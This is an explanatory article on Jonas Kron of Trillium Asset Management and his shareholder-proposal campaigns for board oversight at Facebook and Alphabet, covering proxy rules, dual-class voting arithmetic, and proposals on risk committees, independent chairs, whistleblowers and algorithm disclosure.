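# Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management on tech accountability and AI oversight

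## Who Jonas Kron is and how shareholder proposals work

Jonas Kron is a lawyer and the chief advocacy officer of Trillium Asset Management, a Boston investment firm that uses its clients' shares to press companies on their social and environmental conduct. Since 2017 he has led or spoken for Trillium campaigns asking the boards of Facebook (now Meta) and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to change how they oversee the harms of the companies' products, including AI. The campaigns mainly use shareholder proposals, which are requests that a shareholder places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. These proposals usually do not bind the board, and the founders of both companies hold enough votes to defeat any proposal they dislike.

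### Kron and Trillium

Before joining Trillium, Kron worked as an environmental attorney, a public defender, and outside counsel to several responsible-investment organisations, according to his Trillium biography, *Jonas Kron, Esq*. He holds a law degree and a master's from Vermont Law School, and he sat on the board of US SIF, an association for sustainable investing, from 2017 through 2023. In November 2018 he spoke on a panel at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The SEC's list of panelists (2018) gives his title as senior vice president and director of shareholder advocacy. He received his current title later, and the firm's website still listed him in that post in November 2026. Trillium's team page, *Advocacy & Public Policy*, also lists three directors of shareholder advocacy and an operations analyst, which is one reason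 not to credit every Trillium filing to Kron personally.

Trillium was founded in 1982 and is small. In a comment letter to the SEC, Trillium (2020) reported managing about $3.2 billion. BlackRock, which also had a representative on Kron's 2018 panel, managed over $6 trillion. Dastoor (2020) reported in *Perpetual acquires ESG firm Trillium* that Perpetual, an Australian financial group, completed its purchase of the whole firm in July 2020. A July 2026 stock exchange notice from Perpetual (2026) still lists Trillium among the businesses it owns. According to Colliander (2026) in *EQT:s miljardjakt go trögare*, the Swedish investment company EQT made four proposals to buy Perpetual in three months before Perpetual's board rejected the last one in September 2026 and ended the talks.

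Trillium files proposals on behalf of its clients, who include individuals, religious organisations and charities such as the Park Foundation. A client who wants a proposal filed signs a letter that authorises Trillium to act and directs the company receiving the proposal to send all replies to Trillium. One client foundation may want to press companies on climate and another on racial justice, sometimes at the same company, and Trillium sells both foundations the staff and expertise they need.

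Kron's articles, interviews and speeches at annual meetings are better evidence of what he thinks than the shareholder proposals and the letters arguing for them. The proposals and letters are the firm's text, which Trillium submits for a client, often with co-filers such as state treasurers. They name Kron as the contact, but that doesn't mean he wrote them.

Kron has addressed Washington policymakers both in his own name and on Trillium's behalf. Kron (2017) wrote to the Senate Banking Committee in his own name to defend the rule that governs shareholder proposals. He made the same argument orally at the SEC in 2018 and in a signed statement in 2019. He also signed a fifteen-page comment letter in 2020, but it is written throughout on Trillium's behalf, so its positions are best read as the firm's.

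### From filing to vote

Kron was defending Rule 14a-8, which governs when a company must print a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to every shareholder before the annual meeting with each proposal and the board's recommendation. In 2018, anyone who had held $2,000 or 1% of a company's stock for one year could file a proposal. Business groups thought this threshold was far too low. *Roundtable panelists offer contrasting views on the use of shareholder proposals* (Maine, 2018) reports that at the SEC panel, Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce complained of "zombie proposals" that return year after year without winning a majority, and suggested that the burden may help explain why fewer companies go public. Kron answered that the quality of an idea does not depend on how much stock its author owns, and that $2,000 is a significant sum for some investors.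 He added that proposals made up less than 2% of the items on company ballots, and that fewer than 9% of Russell 3000 companies that had gone public since 2004 had ever received one.

The numbers are good evidence against the complaint about companies going public, but weaker evidence when it comes to the companies Kron has spent his time on. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an article from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counts more than 175 proposals that went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in five years, or about twelve per company per year. In any case, the SEC sided with the critics in September 2020. An investor with $2,000 of stock must now hold it for three years before filing a proposal, and only those with at least $25,000 can file after one year.

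The proposal itself may not exceed 500 words, and the rule gives companies thirteen grounds for leaving one out. Kron (2019), in *Statement of Jonas Kron, SVP, Trillium Asset Management on SEC Open Meeting*, described the drafting as a matter of boiling a large body of material down to the right level of detail while steering clear of all thirteen. (The same statement defends the rule as a check on concentrated corporate power, a theme of his Facebook work.)

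Shareholders file proposals roughly six months before the meeting and use that time to talk with the company. Kron told IR Magazine (*Trillium Asset Management*, 2025) that a proposal is very often "just a placeholder" while the conversation goes on, and he objected to the common view of it as an extreme step. In one example from Trillium's 2020 letter, the firm wrote to twelve companies about protecting employees from discrimination over gender identity. Six met with Trillium, and the other six responded only after receiving a proposal. All twelve eventually agreed to change their policies.

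When a company agrees to enough of what Trillium asks for, Trillium withdraws the proposal before shareholders vote. In 2016 it withdrew one at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, after Akamai committed to using renewable energy for half of its network operations by 2020. Most proposals that reach a ballot are therefore ones where talks failed, and vote counts leave out the firm's easier wins.

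A company that doesn't want to agree to a proposal or hold a vote on it can try to exclude it on one of the thirteen grounds. SEC staff refereed these disputes until they stepped back for the 2026 season. Trillium has found at least one way around an exclusion. *Shareholder Proposals*, a note from the law firm Cooley, recounts that Trillium told one company what it would do if the company left the proposal out: bring it under the company's own bylaws, add several more on corporate governance, and run its own campaign for votes. The company printed the original proposal.

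If the proposal stays on the ballot, the board writes a statement of opposition, which the company must show to the proponent 30 days before the proxy statement goes out. Kron told IR Magazine that he checks it for missing facts and for claims that are false, misleading or impossible to document, and that he needs the chance to tell the company about these problems. The proponent can then file an exempt solicitation with the SEC. This is a public letter that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way but doesn't collect their votes. Some companies publish a reply.

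The proponent has three minutes to speak at the meeting. A shareholder who fails to present a proposal loses the right to file at that company for two years. Most large investors have presumably voted before the meeting, which fits Kron's description of the speech as a chance to change minds on the board, by tone as well as by argument. He thinks the speech counts for less at a virtual meeting, where there is also no chance of running into a director or talking to the shareholder in the next seat.

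After the company counts the votes, the board may do nothing, because even a majority vote is usually only advisory. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) gives the usual view that companies can still feel pressure to take the proposals seriously. Trillium's favourite example is Starbucks, where its proposal on plastic waste lost with 44% of the vote. After long discussions, Trillium withdrew the proposal, and in 2020 Starbucks announced targets that covered plastic and other waste.

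ExxonMobil took longer. Its shareholders voted every year from 2001 to 2014 on a proposal to bar discrimination over sexual orientation. Support peaked at 39.6% in 2008 and had fallen to about half that by 2014, but the company gave way in 2015. Trillium uses this case to show that a losing proposal can be worth repeating even when its support is shrinking, which seems right. It is much less clear that the votes caused the change, since thousands of other companies had made the same promise by 2015, as Trillium notes in its letter. Trillium also has an interest in the rule and chose these examples to defend it.

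In his letter to the Senate, Kron cites more systematic evidence, a 2015 study which found that successful engagements with companies on environmental, social and governance questions came with excess returns of 7.1%, while unsuccessful ones left market value unchanged. Kron concluded that unsuccessful proposals do no harm. But the study, as he describes it, measured engagement in general, and he applies the result to proposals. Companies that agree to a request may also differ from those that refuse in ways that affect their share price, so it is hard to attribute the 7.1% to engagement alone.

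A losing proposal can be resubmitted only if it won enough votes. In early 2020, a proposal that had already gone to several votes needed 10% support to return. The SEC raised that threshold to 25% later that year, and in September 2026 it proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 altogether. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would let state law and each company's governing documents determine the role of shareholder proposals, which would leave investors with something like the bylaw route that Trillium had threatened to use. Investors are fighting the plan. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), published on 1 December, gives talking points for visits to members of Congress. McRitchie is a private investor who sat on the same SEC panel as Kron eight years earlier.

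### Dual-class shares and the independent vote

About three-quarters of listed US companies give every share one vote. Most of the rest have dual-class shares, in which some shares, generally the founders', carry more votes than ordinary ones. The most common ratio, which Alphabet and Meta use, is ten votes to one. Google brought the structure to the technology industry when it went public in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Dual Class Stock* (2021).

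Its defenders say that investors know what they are buying, and that founders need room to pursue unusual ideas without answering to the stock market every quarter. Critics reply that people who put up most of the money should have most of the say, and that founders whom nobody can remove are freer to overpay themselves or spend on vanity projects. The research reviewed in the briefing mostly finds that the structure becomes less valuable to a company over time. Some of it also finds higher valuations at listing and a benefit to innovation, so the evidence against the structure is stronger for companies that listed long ago than for new ones.

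For a proponent the consequence is simple arithmetic. Glass Lewis reports that at the time of the 2026 annual meetings the founders controlled 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, while owning less than 20% of either company's economic value. No proposal can pass there against their wishes, and the official percentage says little about what everybody else wanted. Proponents therefore work out the independent vote, an estimate of support once the votes of executives, directors and founders are removed:

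independent vote = share of votes cast in favour / (1 − insiders' share of votes cast)

The formula assumes that every insider votes against, so all the votes in favour come from outsiders. Dividing those votes by the outsiders' share of the total gives the level of support among outsiders.

Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted in 2026 on proposals to give every share one vote. Both proposals failed under the unequal voting structure they sought to end. Glass Lewis does not say who filed them. Alphabet's proposal received 31.2% of the votes. Outsiders held 47.1% (1 − 0.529), so at least about 66% of the outside vote was in favour (0.312 / 0.471). Meta's proposal received 26.5%, and the same calculation gives about 68% (0.265 / 0.392).

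The "at least" is needed because the formula uses the insiders' share of votes cast, while 52.9% is the founders' share of all available votes. Founders can be expected to use all their votes, but many small investors don't vote. If a tenth of the outside votes at Alphabet went unused, the founders would have cast about 55.5% of the total, and the same 31.2% would mean support from 70% of the outside votes cast. Lower outside turnout would raise that figure further. It would fall only if a founder or another insider voted in favour, which is unlikely on a proposal to strip founders of their extra votes.

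Proponents understandably prefer this number, because 31% looks like a defeat, while 66% suggests that most of the owners the directors are supposed to represent disagree with them. But the estimate can change a lot depending on the assumptions, as Trillium's own figures show. In 2019 its proposal for an independent chair at Facebook (a head of the board who is neither the chief executive nor otherwise tied to management) received 20% of the vote, when the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held 57.7% of the voting power. The formula gives 47% for those two numbers. Trillium's 2020 letter gives 68% and doesn't explain the calculation. The two figures could be reconciled if outsiders used only about 57% of their votes, or if the firm excluded other insiders as well as Zuckerberg. Either is possible, but whether a majority of outsiders *voted* for the proposal depends on which explanation is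 correct.

The letter also attributes the votes outside Zuckerberg's control to "main street investors". These include votes from shares held by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the giant fund managers that the letter criticises for backing too few shareholder proposals.

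## Facebook, 2017 to 2020: a risk committee and an independent chair

In October 2017 Trillium filed a shareholder proposal at Facebook on behalf of the Park Foundation. It asked the board only for a report on the merits of creating a risk oversight committee. The full text is in *Facebook*, an entry in the shareholder proposal tracker run by the advocacy group As You Sow. Kron wanted the committee itself, and he told Quartz that it should examine Facebook's business and technology and also its effects on society. Trillium suggested that members could include experts in journalism, ethics or psychology. Kron cited Exxon as a precedent because it had added a climate scientist to its board.

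### The case for a risk committee

Kron complained that Facebook dealt with its problems in "whack-a-mole" fashion. The proposal already listed many of them, including Russian meddling in US elections and research linking Facebook to depression. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of 87 million users. A month later, Kron and a colleague, Allan Pearce, signed a letter urging other shareholders to vote for the proposal.

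Kron and Pearce argued that so many severe controversies pointed to a failure of governance, which better crisis management would not fix. Facebook's audit committee had some responsibility for risk, but its charter defined its purpose as overseeing accounting, financial reporting and audits. The charter mentioned risk only near the end, in language they called boilerplate. No director's published biography mentioned risk, and as far as they knew Facebook had no chief risk officer. They said a separate risk committee would concentrate on the subject and leave the audit committee free to do its main job.

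This is the best part of the letter, because anyone could check it against Facebook's own documents. The list of scandals, which ran from copyright infringement to ethnic violence in Sri Lanka, is less persuasive because Kron and Pearce did not explain how a committee of part-time directors would have caught any of them sooner.

The closest they came was the example of Microsoft. Under a 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government, Microsoft set up a board committee to oversee its compliance with competition law. When the settlement expired, the board kept the committee and widened its remit to include regulation, public policy and social responsibility. A week after the vote, Kron expanded on the comparison in a Fortune article, Kron and Cianciolo (2018), *Microsoft Does These 2 Things to Stay out of Trouble*. The two things were the policy committee and an independent chair. (Bethany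 Cianciolo shares the byline, but the article is in the first person and calls Trillium "my firm".) Kron wrote that Facebook was spending heavily on its problems without fixing the structural flaw behind them, and that Zuckerberg's cycle of apologies and new controversies had shown he was "unable or unwilling" to deal with the company's effects on society.

Kron said the two features were a fundamental part of Microsoft's success, but his evidence is one company that had them and did well. Microsoft also set up its committee as part of a settlement with the government, which is much stronger pressure than an advisory vote.

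A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that Trillium was asking for something that already existed, because the audit committee oversaw risk. The board took the same position in its statement of opposition. The committee did have a general duty to discuss "major financial risk and enterprise exposures," but Trillium and Facebook disagreed over whether it would spend any time on election interference.

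Shareholders voted on 31 May 2018, and the proposal received 11.6%, below the 15–20% that Kron had told Quartz Facebook would be unable to ignore. Open MIC, a nonprofit that had helped to develop the proposal, first put support among independent shareholders at almost 50% and later at more than 45%, and Kron used 45% in his article. According to the official count in Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2018), about 696 million votes were in favour and 5,326 million against. Shares with ten votes each carried 4,441 million votes at the meeting. If insiders held all of those shares and voted against the proposal, it won 44% of the remaining votes, so 45% is about right and "almost 50%" was too high.

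### What the board changed

Two weeks later the board did something close to what Trillium wanted. Under Facebook's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2018), which took effect on 14 June, the audit committee gained a new name and three new subjects to review with management at least once a year:

- privacy and data use, including compliance with a US Federal Trade Commission order and European data law;
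- community safety and security, meaning the major ways in which people can use Facebook's services to cause harm or undermine public safety or the public interest;
- cybersecurity.

Facebook posted the charter on its website without announcing it. Kron welcomed the change in Open MIC's *Following Pressure From Shareholders, Facebook Board Adopts New Focus*, saying he expected it to reduce the number of serious controversies, "depending on implementation". In Business Insider's *Facebook quietly made a huge concession to shareholders*, he said the committee needed enough authority to make managers answer to it, and that it should meet quarterly, or twice a year at a minimum. The charter already required quarterly meetings, but it required each of the new reviews only once a year.

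The board had accepted most of the tasks but rejected the structure. It created no separate committee, and the audit committee kept all its accounting work, which Kron and Pearce had given as a reason for not relying on it. Every member still needed accounting or financial experience, whereas Trillium had psychologists and journalists in mind. The committee could investigate any matter and hire its own experts at Facebook's expense, so it could look beyond management's reports if the directors chose to.

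The timing and the close match in content suggest that the proposal had some influence. Trillium filed it five months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, so it was not simply following the news. SumOfUs' *Consumer Group Rallies Facebook Shareholders, Investment Funds to Oppose Election of Zuckerberg* reported before the meeting that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, had backed the proposal.

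But by June 2018 the board had plenty of other reasons to act. Trillium itself said that Cambridge Analytica had cut Facebook's market value by $90 billion in eleven days, and Congress had questioned Zuckerberg in April. The new charter refers by name to the Federal Trade Commission order and to Europe's new privacy regulation, which had nothing to do with Trillium. The board could easily have added privacy and security to some committee's duties that summer without any proposal. I expect Trillium had the most influence on the broad duty to review threats to "the public interest", which the board seems less likely to have added on its own.

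By 2020 the board was also preparing a separate privacy committee, according to Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020). The Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for mishandling personal data, so the committee was more likely a response to the regulator than to shareholders.

Kron's own test, a harder one, is whether the change stemmed the flow of controversies. In 2022 another investor, Harrington Investments, argued that it had not. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (FB) 2022 Shareholder Proposals* (2022) sets out Harrington's request for an independent assessment of how well the renamed committee was overseeing risks to public safety and the public interest. Harrington's reasons were that harmful revelations had continued and that audit committees often lack the time, skills and support to deal with risk. Trillium had made much the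 same point about Facebook's audit committee four years earlier.

The supporting statement cites Facebook's own finding that 32% of girls who felt bad about their bodies felt worse after using Instagram. The statement appears in *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee at FACEBOOK, INC*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). Outsiders can't know what the committee discussed or what would have happened without it, so none of this proves that it failed. That uncertainty was a good reason to ask for an assessment. The proposal received 10.46% of the vote.

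### The independent chair

Facebook shareholders had already voted on a 2017 proposal for an independent chair, Kron's other lesson from Microsoft. Scroll.in's *Facebook shareholders seek to replace Mark Zuckerberg with independent board chairperson* reported that four members of SumOfUs, a consumer campaign group, filed it using their own shares. Trillium did not file the proposal, though newspapers often treated it as part of Trillium's campaign. By the proponents' count, it won 51% of the independent vote.

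Trillium took up the idea in 2018. *Shareholder Wants Zuckerberg Out as Chairman After Facebook Loses $146 Billion* (Morris, 2018) reported on 26 July that the firm had filed its proposal hours after a disappointing earnings report. But *Why Facebook's Activist Investors Have No Chance of Ousting Mark Zuckerberg* (Meyer, 2018) reported that it had filed in June, before the share price fell.

In October the state treasurers of Illinois, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania joined as co-filers, along with New York City's comptroller, Scott Stringer, who acted for the city's pension funds. The treasurers of Connecticut and Oregon followed. These officials represented far larger holdings in Facebook than Trillium's, which were worth about $11 million. Connecticut's stake alone was worth about $128 million in June 2019. The officials also answer to voters or public employees, which made it harder to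 dismiss the proposal as the project of a small ethical investment firm.

Kron expected a new chair to limit Zuckerberg's control but not end it. Zuckerberg would remain chief executive and keep his majority of the votes, but he would no longer have "a completely free hand to muscle his way through decisions", Kron told the New York Times in a passage that pbokelly (2018) reposted in *How Mark Zuckerberg Became Too Big to Fail*. In *Scandal Plagued Facebook Needs Independent Board Chair*, an article for Proxy Preview, Kron described Zuckerberg as "accountable only to himself" and an independent chair as one of many solutions that Facebook would need.

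He presented the proposal at the annual meeting on 30 May 2019, which Zuckerberg chaired. In the speech, published by Trillium Asset Management (2019), he argued that it is risky to concentrate too much power in "one person – any person". This general principle let Kron make his case without asking investors to think badly of Zuckerberg, whose company had made many of them a great deal of money. He argued that Facebook's size and its poorly understood effects on society made the principle more urgent, and that combining the jobs of chair and chief executive had severely limited the board's oversight. Each job, he said, was also demanding enough to need a separate person, especially while Facebook was rebuilding its products around privacy.

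Kron then addressed the objection that Facebook already had a lead independent director, a board member who represents the independent directors when the chief executive is also chair. He acknowledged that the board had recently spelled out her powers, but said that she did not have the same authority as a chair. Facebook's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2020) support his point. The chair schedules and runs board meetings. The lead director can call separate meetings and helps to evaluate the chief executive, but because he is also the chair, she has to coordinate with him on the agenda.

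His argument from other companies' practice is weaker. Kron named Alphabet, Apple, Autodesk and Microsoft as successful companies with independent chairs, and he wrote in the Proxy Preview article that the structure was "virtually everywhere". According to the same article, though, 45.6% of S&P 500 companies combined the roles of chair and chief executive. Alphabet is also an awkward model, since Trillium's next campaigns were about harms there.

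### Facebook's answer

Facebook's 2020 proxy statement makes the company's case most fully. The board wrote that having a founder and controlling shareholder as both chair and CEO was most effective for Facebook, and that it should be free to decide the question according to circumstances. It did not expect an independent chair to appreciably improve direction or performance, and thought the change "could cause inefficiency in board and management function and relations". Most directors were independent under stock exchange rules, and only independent directors sat on the committees.

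The worry about inefficiency is reasonable, because a chair who disagrees with a chief executive holding most of the votes can slow decisions down, and Zuckerberg could eventually replace that chair. Kron would presumably answer that some decisions at Facebook needed slowing down. In defending its dual-class shares, the board argued that freedom from short-term pressure had allowed Facebook to spend heavily on privacy and safety at the expense of profit. That is an advantage of founder control, but it depends on the founder wanting to spend the money.

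The board's last argument was that shareholders had rejected the idea in 2017 and 2019. This is true, but Zuckerberg's votes alone were enough to reject it.

At the 2019 meeting, an investor asked Zuckerberg whether he would step down as chair, and he talked about government regulation instead (Abril, 2019, *Angry Facebook Shareholders Fail to Dislodge Mark Zuckerberg as Chairman*). Someone else asked the lead independent director, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, whether she would call a private session of the board to discuss it. "The answer is no," she said, adding that she and the board were comfortable with the arrangement. She may have sincerely believed that it worked, but she declined even to hold the discussion, days before the vote count showed what outside investors thought.

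### Counting the 2019 vote

The proposal received 20% of all votes and, by the proponents' count, 68% of the independent vote. Trillium had told shareholders in April that even 30% or 40% of outside shares would send a powerful message. Trillium Asset Management's *Dramatic 68% vote for Independent Board Chair Strengthens Investors' Call for Change* (2019) explains the calculation that Trillium's 2020 letter to the SEC leaves out:

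1,139 million votes in favour / (5,686 million votes cast − 4,011 million insider votes) = 68%

The official results in Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2019) support the figure. The number of insider votes almost exactly matches the votes carried by all the ten-vote shares at the meeting. Low turnout mostly explains the gap between 68% and the 47% from the simple formula. Outsiders had about 2.9 billion votes available and cast only 57% of them on this proposal, so the clear majority of outside votes cast in favour was about 39% of the outside votes available.

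Large fund managers were among the supporters of an independent chair. In December 2019 the Rhode Island General Treasurer's *Treasurer Magaziner, Investors Renew Call for Facebook's Zuckerberg to Step Down* listed BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street among those that had voted for one. Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Morgan Stanley were among those that had sided with Zuckerberg, and Kron publicly urged them to reconsider before the next meeting.

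The investors filed the proposal again in 2020. Support fell to 19.5% of all votes and 63.8% of the independent vote, according to Trillium Asset Management's *Facebook, Inc* (2020), and Zuckerberg stayed on as chair.

The risk committee proposal had won much less support, but a real change followed within two weeks. The most likely explanation is that adding duties to an existing committee took nothing from Zuckerberg, while appointing an independent chair would have meant giving up one of his two jobs. The crisis of spring 2018 probably also helped.

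### After 2020

Trillium's leading role at the company appears to have ended with the 2020 vote. The next proposal for an independent chair used nearly the same text and received 16.09%, according to PRI's *Independent Board Chair at FACEBOOK, INC*, which does not name the filer. For 2022, the Investor Alliance lists officials at the Vermont and Illinois treasuries as the contacts, and it does not list Trillium beside any of the nine proposals it describes. Vermont went further than Trillium on director independence. Its preliminary analysis found only two of the ten directors completely independent, using a much stricter standard than the stock exchange definition the company relied on.

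A 2024 proposal addressed the narrower question of the lead director's powers over the agenda, the weakness Kron had pointed to in his speech. By 2026, the proposals had extended to AI. Vote counts reproduced by Boardroom Alpha show that a proposal for a report on oversight of Meta's use of data in AI received 10% of the vote, or at least 26% of the independent vote by the usual formula. Another proposal asked Meta to publish its results separately for each class of shares, which would have given investors an official figure in place of the proponents' estimates. It received 20% of the vote, or at least 51% of the independent vote by one of those estimates.

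## Alphabet, 2020 to 2023: whistleblowers and disclosure about algorithms

In 2020, Trillium brought a proposal about whistleblowers to Alphabet. Open MIC, the nonprofit that had worked on the Facebook risk committee, helped organise it. Trillium had far more money in Alphabet than in Facebook. The Verge's *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections* put its Alphabet holding at roughly $140 million in April 2021.

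### Protecting whistleblowers

The first proposal was for a report on Alphabet's whistleblower policies and practices. Trillium was concerned for employees who object to the company's conduct on ethical or human rights grounds. In 2019 Google had fired four employees who helped lead internal organising, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Want Google to Protect — Not Punish — Employees Who Voice Human Rights*. In a statement published there, Kron said the company should protect employees who tell management "don't be evil", Google's old motto.

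The board replied that its policies were adequate. Glass Lewis also advised investors to vote against the proposal because Alphabet's policy was in line with Amazon's and Facebook's and banned retaliation as the law required, according to a Forbes article reproduced in Global Sustain's *Institutional Investors Are Pressuring Boards To Focus On Whistleblower Protections* (2021). Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2020) reports that the proposal received 4.92% of the vote.

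That December Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team and was working on a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. In February 2021 it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had used a script to search her own emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said Mitchell had violated its security policies.

Trillium returned with a stronger request, urging the board to oversee a third-party review of how well the whistleblower policies protected human rights and to publish a report on it. Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet* (2021) cites Gebru's dismissal and an allegation by the National Labor Relations Board, a US federal agency, that Google had illegally fired and surveilled employees involved in labour organising. Kron told The Verge that Alphabet had called everything "hunky dory" a year earlier, but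 that events since had shown otherwise.

Alphabet answered that its policies strictly prohibited retaliation. It also said it had improved its investigations since September 2020 and now let employees disclose the facts behind sexual harassment claims. Kron responded in the Forbes article that, whatever the policy was, "it doesn't seem to be working", and that the company needed an outside audit.

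Mitchell's case shows why investors could learn more from an audit than from the policy. A company can ban retaliation in writing and still punish a critic for breaking some other rule. Open MIC's associate director, Hannah Lucal, told The Verge that Google used trade secrets and data policy as an excuse to do this. Google's account may equally be true, and only someone with access to the files could check.

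Gebru's case fits the request less well. She had raised concerns about racism and sexism at Google, but she was also writing a research paper, and a policy written for reports of misconduct may not cover a dispute over research. The law may not cover it either. In March 2021 Google employees asked legislatures for stronger protection for AI researchers, calling the existing legal arrangements "wholly insufficient", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Alphabet Shareholder Requests Stronger Whistleblower Protections for Google Employees*. If they were right, Alphabet's compliance with the law, which Glass Lewis cited, did little to show that these researchers were protected.

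Kron's main argument, as he told The Verge, was that "whistleblowers protect investors, not management." He said they always embarrass managers, who therefore have a personal reason not to protect them, and always help investors protect a company's long-term value.

The first half is persuasive, because managers can hide a problem from shareholders until it becomes expensive, and an employee who speaks up early makes that harder. But "always" goes too far, because some of the employees in Trillium's own examples objected to government contracts that presumably made money for Alphabet. Shareholders could lose from a successful protest even if the public gained. Trillium's statistical evidence was a 2019 George Washington University report, which found that companies with more whistleblower reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. However, well-run companies may simply have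 both more reports and fewer fines, and the number of reports only indirectly measures how well a company protects whistleblowers.

Before the 2021 vote, Trillium expected support to double or triple. PRI's *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records that it slightly more than doubled, to 10.38%. One supporter was USS, the British universities' pension fund, which said only that it would welcome more information about the whistleblower policies. Under the SEC's 2020 rule changes, a company could leave out a proposal that had already gone to two votes if the latest one brought less than 15%, so Trillium could not be sure of a third attempt. This may be one reason Trillium chose a different subject in 2022.

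### A deliberately loose request

The new proposal concerned algorithmic systems, the software that decides, for example, which ads and videos a person sees. Trillium filed it in the name of one of its own funds, the Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund, and other investors joined. The text in Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022) asks the company to "go above and beyond its existing disclosures" by publishing more figures on these systems and describing them more fully. It leaves the exact disclosures to management but suggests three:

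- how Alphabet uses algorithmic systems to target and deliver ads;
- the systems' error rates;
- their effects on what users can say and what they experience.

Trillium also suggested that management consider using standards from the Mozilla Foundation and researchers at New York University for transparency about algorithms and ads. It repeated the request word for word in 2023, this time on behalf of a John Hancock fund.

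The wording is vague for good reasons. A company can exclude a proposal that interferes too closely in its ordinary business, so demanding particular error rates on particular products would have been risky. A company can also exclude a request it has already substantially carried out, and the phrase "above and beyond" makes it harder for Alphabet to claim it has done so. Outsiders also don't know which figures Alphabet collects, and an investor who would vote for more openness in general might not agree with a detailed list.

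The vagueness also meant that Alphabet could have met the request with almost any new figure, and investors would have had no standard for judging whether it was enough. The broad wording let the board respond to the most intrusive reading of the request, that Alphabet disclose proprietary details, which Trillium had not specifically asked for.

### The harms Trillium cited

The most precise figure in the proposal comes from The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology companies. Trillium quoted its 2021 finding that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms. The investigation concerned a blocklist for placing ads on YouTube, and the percentage depends on which terms the reporters chose to test. Somebody at Google probably wrote the blocklist, so the finding is better evidence of a questionable policy than of an algorithm making errors. Google's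 motive is also unclear from the figure. It might have been trying to keep hostile advertisers away from activists' videos, or to spare advertisers from controversy.

Trillium's most serious example is the murder of 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. According to the proposal, the country's Royal Commission found that content on YouTube had radicalised the killer. An official inquiry's finding deserves a lot of weight, but as Trillium states it, the finding is about content rather than recommendations. The killer could have reached that content through links on other websites or through YouTube's recommendations, and only the second would implicate its recommendation system. The proposal might have brought out relevant data, such as how often the system recommends extremist videos.

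Trillium wrote that Google fired Gebru after her research found that its technology could perpetuate racism and sexism. This account doesn't establish that the research was the reason she was fired, or show how often any Google system discriminates. But it does give investors a reason to want outside evidence, because a company that pushes out its internal critics is a less reliable judge of its own products.

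The 2022 text also cited a lawsuit by Black video creators who accused YouTube of racial discrimination. Trillium dropped the reference to this allegation in 2023.

Trillium's page in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) 2022 Shareholder Proposals* (2022), which lists Kron as the contact, puts regulatory risk first among its reasons for disclosure. US lawmakers had introduced bills that would require audits for discrimination or a version of a service with a more transparent algorithm, and the European Union was preparing rules on recommendation systems and online ads. Even an investor who doubted that Google's systems were biased could therefore want to know whether those systems would pass an audit.

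### Kron's case and the board's answer

Kron's public comments were broader than this financial argument. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2022 Alphabet Shareholder Proposals* (2022), he called fairness, accountability and transparency central to AI's "utility and safety to society" and added, "Let's get this right, before it is too late." The first remark also appears word for word in the proposal, so it is unclear whether Kron was quoting the firm's text or had written it himself.

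He presented the proposal at the 2023 annual meeting and built his speech on a list of former Alphabet employees who had warned about the risks of AI. IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI* quotes him as saying that this "steady stream of voices" should concern investors, and that Alphabet's decisions affected society, "in particular marginalized communities and the economy". (The article dates the meeting to 1 June without giving a year. But it names the John Hancock fund, which filed only in 2023, and Alphabet's own record puts that meeting on 2 June.)

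The speech continued the whistleblower campaign in a different form. Former employees know things about Alphabet's systems that shareholders don't, and several people raising similar concerns are harder to dismiss than one. But they may be unrepresentative, since colleagues who think the company is careful have less reason to speak out. Their warnings are a good reason to ask for data but can't replace it.

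The board recommended a vote against the proposal in both years. In 2022 it pointed to what Google already published, including explanations of how Search works, the rules for YouTube and ads, and an annual report on ad safety. It said that multiple academic and journalistic studies had found Google's services reliable and free of improper bias, but did not name them. It argued that further details would not be meaningful to investors but could reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate search rankings or get around Google's protections.

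Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* makes a longer case, adding a warning about users' privacy and a section on AI. The board listed newer measures, such as a programme that gives researchers more access to YouTube data, and said the company was developing transparency tools for Search and Ads. It also said Alphabet had shared its AI disclosures with Trillium. According to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, investors in the wider campaign had complained a year earlier that the company often did not respond to requests for dialogue.

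### What disclosure could show, and what it could cost

The board wrote that transparency can be effective and safe when it explains what an algorithm "is intended to do and how it works in general terms". Trillium wanted to know how the systems performed in practice. The documents that Alphabet listed mostly did not cover this, since even a complete and accurate description of what a system is intended to do does not show whether it regularly fails.

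In its 2022 proxy statement, Alphabet reported that Google had blocked or removed about 3.1 billion ads for breaking its rules. The figure shows that Google enforces its rules on a large scale, but not how many of those ads were harmless or how many harmful ones got through. With estimates of both, an investor could see whether the system was improving and compare it with what regulators were likely to demand.

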